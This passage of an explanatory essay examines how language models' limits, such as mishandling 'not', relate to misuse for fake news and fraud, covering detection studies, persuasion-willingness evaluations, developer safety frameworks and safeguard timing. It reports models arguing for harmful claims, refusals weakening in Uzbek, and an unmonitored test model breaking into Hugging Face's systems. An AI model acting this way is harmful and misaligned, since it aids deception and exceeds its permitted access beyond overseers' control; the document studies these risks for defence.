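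A user who believes the answer about coughing could die, so the answer was both a limit and a harm. Lin and colleagues also cited disinformation and fraud as reasons for their work, arguing that reliably truthful models would be harder to use for deception. That is true only if a model stays truthful when its user asks it to lie. GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, but no propagandist would give it that instruction. A developer would have to build the restriction in, and a propagandist could still ask for true but misleading facts.

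### What style cannot reveal

Zellers and colleagues' detector could usually distinguish Grover's articles from human-written news. But honest writers use models too, so a reader who learns that a model wrote an article still doesn't know whether it is true. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same kind of detector could distinguish a model's false text from its true text.

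In one experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and annotators labeled its answers true or false. In another, a program took articles from The New York Times, deleted some uses of "not" or "no", and added the same number elsewhere. The researchers retrained the detector on examples from each task before testing it.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written articles, and articles with one machine-written sentence added | 95% |
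| True and false answers, all written by Grover | 71% |
| Original articles, and articles with ten negations changed | 65% |
| Original articles, and articles with two negations changed | 53% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on each task. Even the 71% overstates the detector's ability, because the false answers tended to be longer, and a program that looked only at length was right 56% of the time.

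People also had trouble. When shown articles with two changed negations, they caught only 59% of the altered ones, even though the researchers had highlighted every negation. Some of those misses were reasonable, because an added "not" did not always change the meaning. On Grover's answers, a volunteer who had only the text scored 68 out of 100, slightly below the detector's 71. Another who could look things up scored 84. Each condition had only one volunteer, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that looking up a fact works better than studying the prose.

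Schuster and colleagues therefore recommended work on other defences, such as automated fact-checking and studying how a story spreads. A fact-checking program has to work out whether a source supports or contradicts a claim, so it needs the kind of understanding that research on limits measures. If it mishandles "not", it may treat a reliable report that the polling stations are open as support for a false claim that they are not. The negation study gives anyone who plans to use models as fact-checkers a reason to worry more about fake news.

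### Whether a model will, as well as whether it can

A model may fail to produce propaganda because it lacks the ability or because its developer trained it to refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured willingness separately from ability. They told each model to persuade someone of a claim, using 600 claims that ranged from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of serious violent crime. Another model played the person, who always began by disagreeing, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time. Because the person was simulated, the researchers could include claims that would be unethical to test on people.

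GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 most harmful claims. When the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training evidently covered requests to help commit a crime much better than requests to talk someone else into one. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for about 30% of these claims, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of them.

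Qwen3-32b, an open model, often replied without either refusing or trying to persuade. Kowal and colleagues suggested that it was either hesitant or unable to argue for such acts. Further training or a different prompt may overcome hesitancy, while a real inability would hold the propagandist back for longer. When a model does try to persuade, the test doesn't show that its messages would persuade a person, although other experiments have found that models can raise belief in conspiracy theories.

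Publishing the results led to fixes. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers told Google about their results, and that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme claims than earlier versions. FAR.AI, the research group behind the test, also described large reductions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

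The improvement did not last at Google. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for fewer than 10% of the most harmful claims, while Gemini 3 Pro argued for almost all of them. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. Developers have to train and test refusals again with each model, so a good result for one release is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

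Limits in a model's understanding can also weaken its refusals. In a five-week student project, Begmuratov tested four models with downloadable weights on 100 conspiracy theories, and the models argued for 85% to 100% of the theories. Small models' safety training also worked less well in Uzbek, a language with relatively little training text, probably because a model that understands a language poorly is worse at recognising harmful requests in it. If so, poor understanding makes such a model easier to misuse, provided it can still write passable Uzbek.

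### Repairs that help both sides

Fixing a weakness can also make a model more useful to a propagandist. In the earlier invented example, fixing the model's handling of "not" would cut the cost of a usable text from $1.28 to $0.64. The same fix would improve a fact-checking program, and who gains more depends largely on whether a person checks the model's work.

Suppose a platform uses a model to check a million posts a day, of which 10,000 are false. If the model correctly judges 95% of both the true and the false posts, it catches 9,500 false ones but also flags 49,500 true ones. Only 16% of the flagged posts are false, so the platform can't delete them automatically. If accuracy rises to 99.5%, the model catches 9,950 false posts and wrongly flags 4,950 true ones, so 67% of the flagged posts are false. That is still too low for automatic deletion, but people now have 14,900 posts to review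 instead of 59,000.

Making a model more consistent helps a propagandist who already reads every draft much less than it helps a fraudster who lets the model write to victims without supervision. Such a repair therefore tends to help defenders more than it helps the propagandist, but not necessarily more than it helps the fraudster.

Developers should repair a model's weaknesses even when those weaknesses hinder misuse, because the model's errors harm patients and job applicants. Developers will also fix the faults that customers complain about in any case. Before releasing a repaired model, they should identify which kinds of misuse the fault had hindered and test for those.

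### Where limits do set priorities

Developers already use models' limits to set priorities for some dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds of ability for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote that until then its "models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

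This resembles the inference that the reader of the negation study makes, but it has much better support. The evaluations for biological weapons, for example, test whether a model can help with the stages of making one, including solving problems in the laboratory. OpenAI also tries to find the most that a determined attacker could get from a model by testing versions that almost never refuse, with the best available tools. It still treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Concluding from a model's limits that fake news is a low priority would require tests of that kind for deception.

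### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of the framework's categories until OpenAI removed it in April 2025. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company said it would no longer assess this risk before releasing a model. Instead, it would rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

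OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm that is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also said that many of the risks from persuasion called for society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content comes from.

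This explanation holds even if models are good at language and persuasion. The severity threshold alone probably excludes most fake news. A false report that keeps a few hundred voters at home could change who governs a town, but it kills nobody and causes little financial loss. This is a weakness in the criteria as a general guide to priorities, because they include deaths and financial losses but not damage to elections. The weakness matters less if OpenAI deals with such harm well by other means.

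Critics doubted that it would. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks a lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapon or a cyberattack.

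Testing whether a model is willing to persuade is faster than testing how well it persuades, which takes many participants. Kowal and colleagues could test a commercial model's willingness in about ten minutes. Google reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than earlier models, but Kowal and colleagues pointed out that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5. Google had tested too few people to tell whether the increase was real, so its null result, like a finding that a model has some limitation, is less reassuring than it sounds.

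Google DeepMind nevertheless took the opposite course from OpenAI. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A model that reaches this threshold must pass a safety review before external release.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for the other three but none for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. The company still prefers monitoring after release.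 It found the Russian and Iranian operations described earlier this way, but it cannot monitor people who use another company's model or run one themselves.

### Starting before a limit disappears

Safeguards take time to build, so waiting for a limit to disappear can leave people unprotected. Suppose a model's inconsistency currently prevents a kind of automated fraud, and there is an even chance that a new model will remove this obstacle in 12 months. A safeguard takes 18 months to build. If work starts only when the obstacle disappears, the safeguard is ready in month 30, after 18 months of exposure. If work starts now, it is ready in month 18, after 6 months of exposure. Since there is only a 50% chance of any exposure, the expected figures are:

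- starting later: 0.5 × 18 = 9 months
- starting now: 0.5 × 6 = 3 months

Starting now risks spending money on a safeguard nobody needs, because there is a 50% chance that the limit will remain. If the safeguard costs $6 million, starting now means spending the full amount, while waiting means spending $3 million on average. The extra $3 million reduces expected exposure by six months, so it is worth spending if the fraud would do more than $500,000 of harm a month. This threshold depends heavily on the chance that the limit disappears.

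| Chance that the limit disappears in month 12 | Expected exposure if work starts then | Expected exposure if work starts now | Monthly harm above which starting now is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 0.6 months | $4.5 million |
| 50% | 9 months | 3 months | $500,000 |
| 90% | 16.2 months | 5.4 months | about $56,000 |

Research on limits can help people estimate that chance. A fault that has shrunk with every new model will probably disappear soon, while one that has survived several rounds of improvement may last. Without such research, people planning safeguards would have to guess which row applied to them.

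Building this safeguard also takes 18 months of engineers' time, which they could have spent reducing the errors in medical advice that are already hurting people. A compromise is to do the cheap early work now and put off the rest. Suppose the first six months are design work that costs $600,000. If the team does only that and then waits, expected exposure falls from 9 months to 6 for an extra $300,000 on average, or $100,000 for each month avoided. Building everything now would avoid another 3 months for a further $2.7 million, or $900,000 for each month. This comparison assumes that the design will still be useful a year later, which it may not be if models change a great deal.

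None of this applies to misuse that is possible despite the limit. An editor can already publish fake articles written by a model that mishandles "not", so delaying a safeguard against them by a year leaves people exposed to them for longer.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a limit on a model's abilities can disappear with little warning, even for its developer. In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and expected to update its framework before it had one. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that after evaluations over "the past few days" it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. By August 18 it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*,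 it confirmed that the model met the threshold.

Meanwhile, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI could respond to these cybersecurity cases by pausing its own work, but nobody can pause a model once propagandists have downloaded it.

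### What authors write about harm

Papers about language models are an obvious place to explain any connection between limits and misuse. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,580 ethics statements from computational linguistics papers published in 2022 and 2023. More than a third of the statements raised no ethical concern. Among the rest, bias was the most common concern, followed by misuse, privacy and misinformation. Mentions of misinformation increased in 2023.

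Researchers in this field think about misuse, but many say little about it. In 2023, 67% of the statements included a general disclaimer, for example that the work followed a code of ethics, while 40% listed concerns and 27% gave advice on avoiding harm. The study did not separate papers on limits from papers that introduce new systems, so it doesn't show whether people who document models' failures are more or less likely to mention misuse. It also covers only the papers in which a program could find a statement, about a fifth of those searched.

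Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked four small models with downloadable weights to list the concerns in each statement. The models did fairly well, but they often mistook disclaimers for concerns. When one statement said that its authors did "not foresee any significant harm", Llama 3 listed "significant harm" as a concern. Using these models to count how often researchers worry about misuse would give an inflated figure, because the models have the same weakness with negation that the negation study measured.

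### What a limitation paper should report

Karamolegkou and colleagues recommend that authors go beyond disclaimers and explain the likely effects of their work. A paper about a limit can do this in a few sentences. It should name the models and versions tested and give the dates, because a reader two years later will otherwise take the result as current. It should also state what the result does not imply and which harms it does not affect. This precision protects the credibility that, as Bowman argued, researchers need when they warn of harm.

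There is a risk that such sentences become another disclaimer that authors copy from paper to paper. Authors can reduce it by tying each sentence to the ability they tested. They don't have to predict how propagandists will behave, which few linguists are qualified to do, but they do know what their test left out. A paper on negation could include something like this:

The tests covered eight models, with the versions and dates listed below, and used short factual questions with and without "not". They did not measure how well or how persuasively the models write. A person who edits a model's text can remove many mistakes with negation, so the results are no reason to expect less harm from edited fake news. These mistakes may hinder a fraud more if a model carries it out alone, but the tests did not include long conversations.
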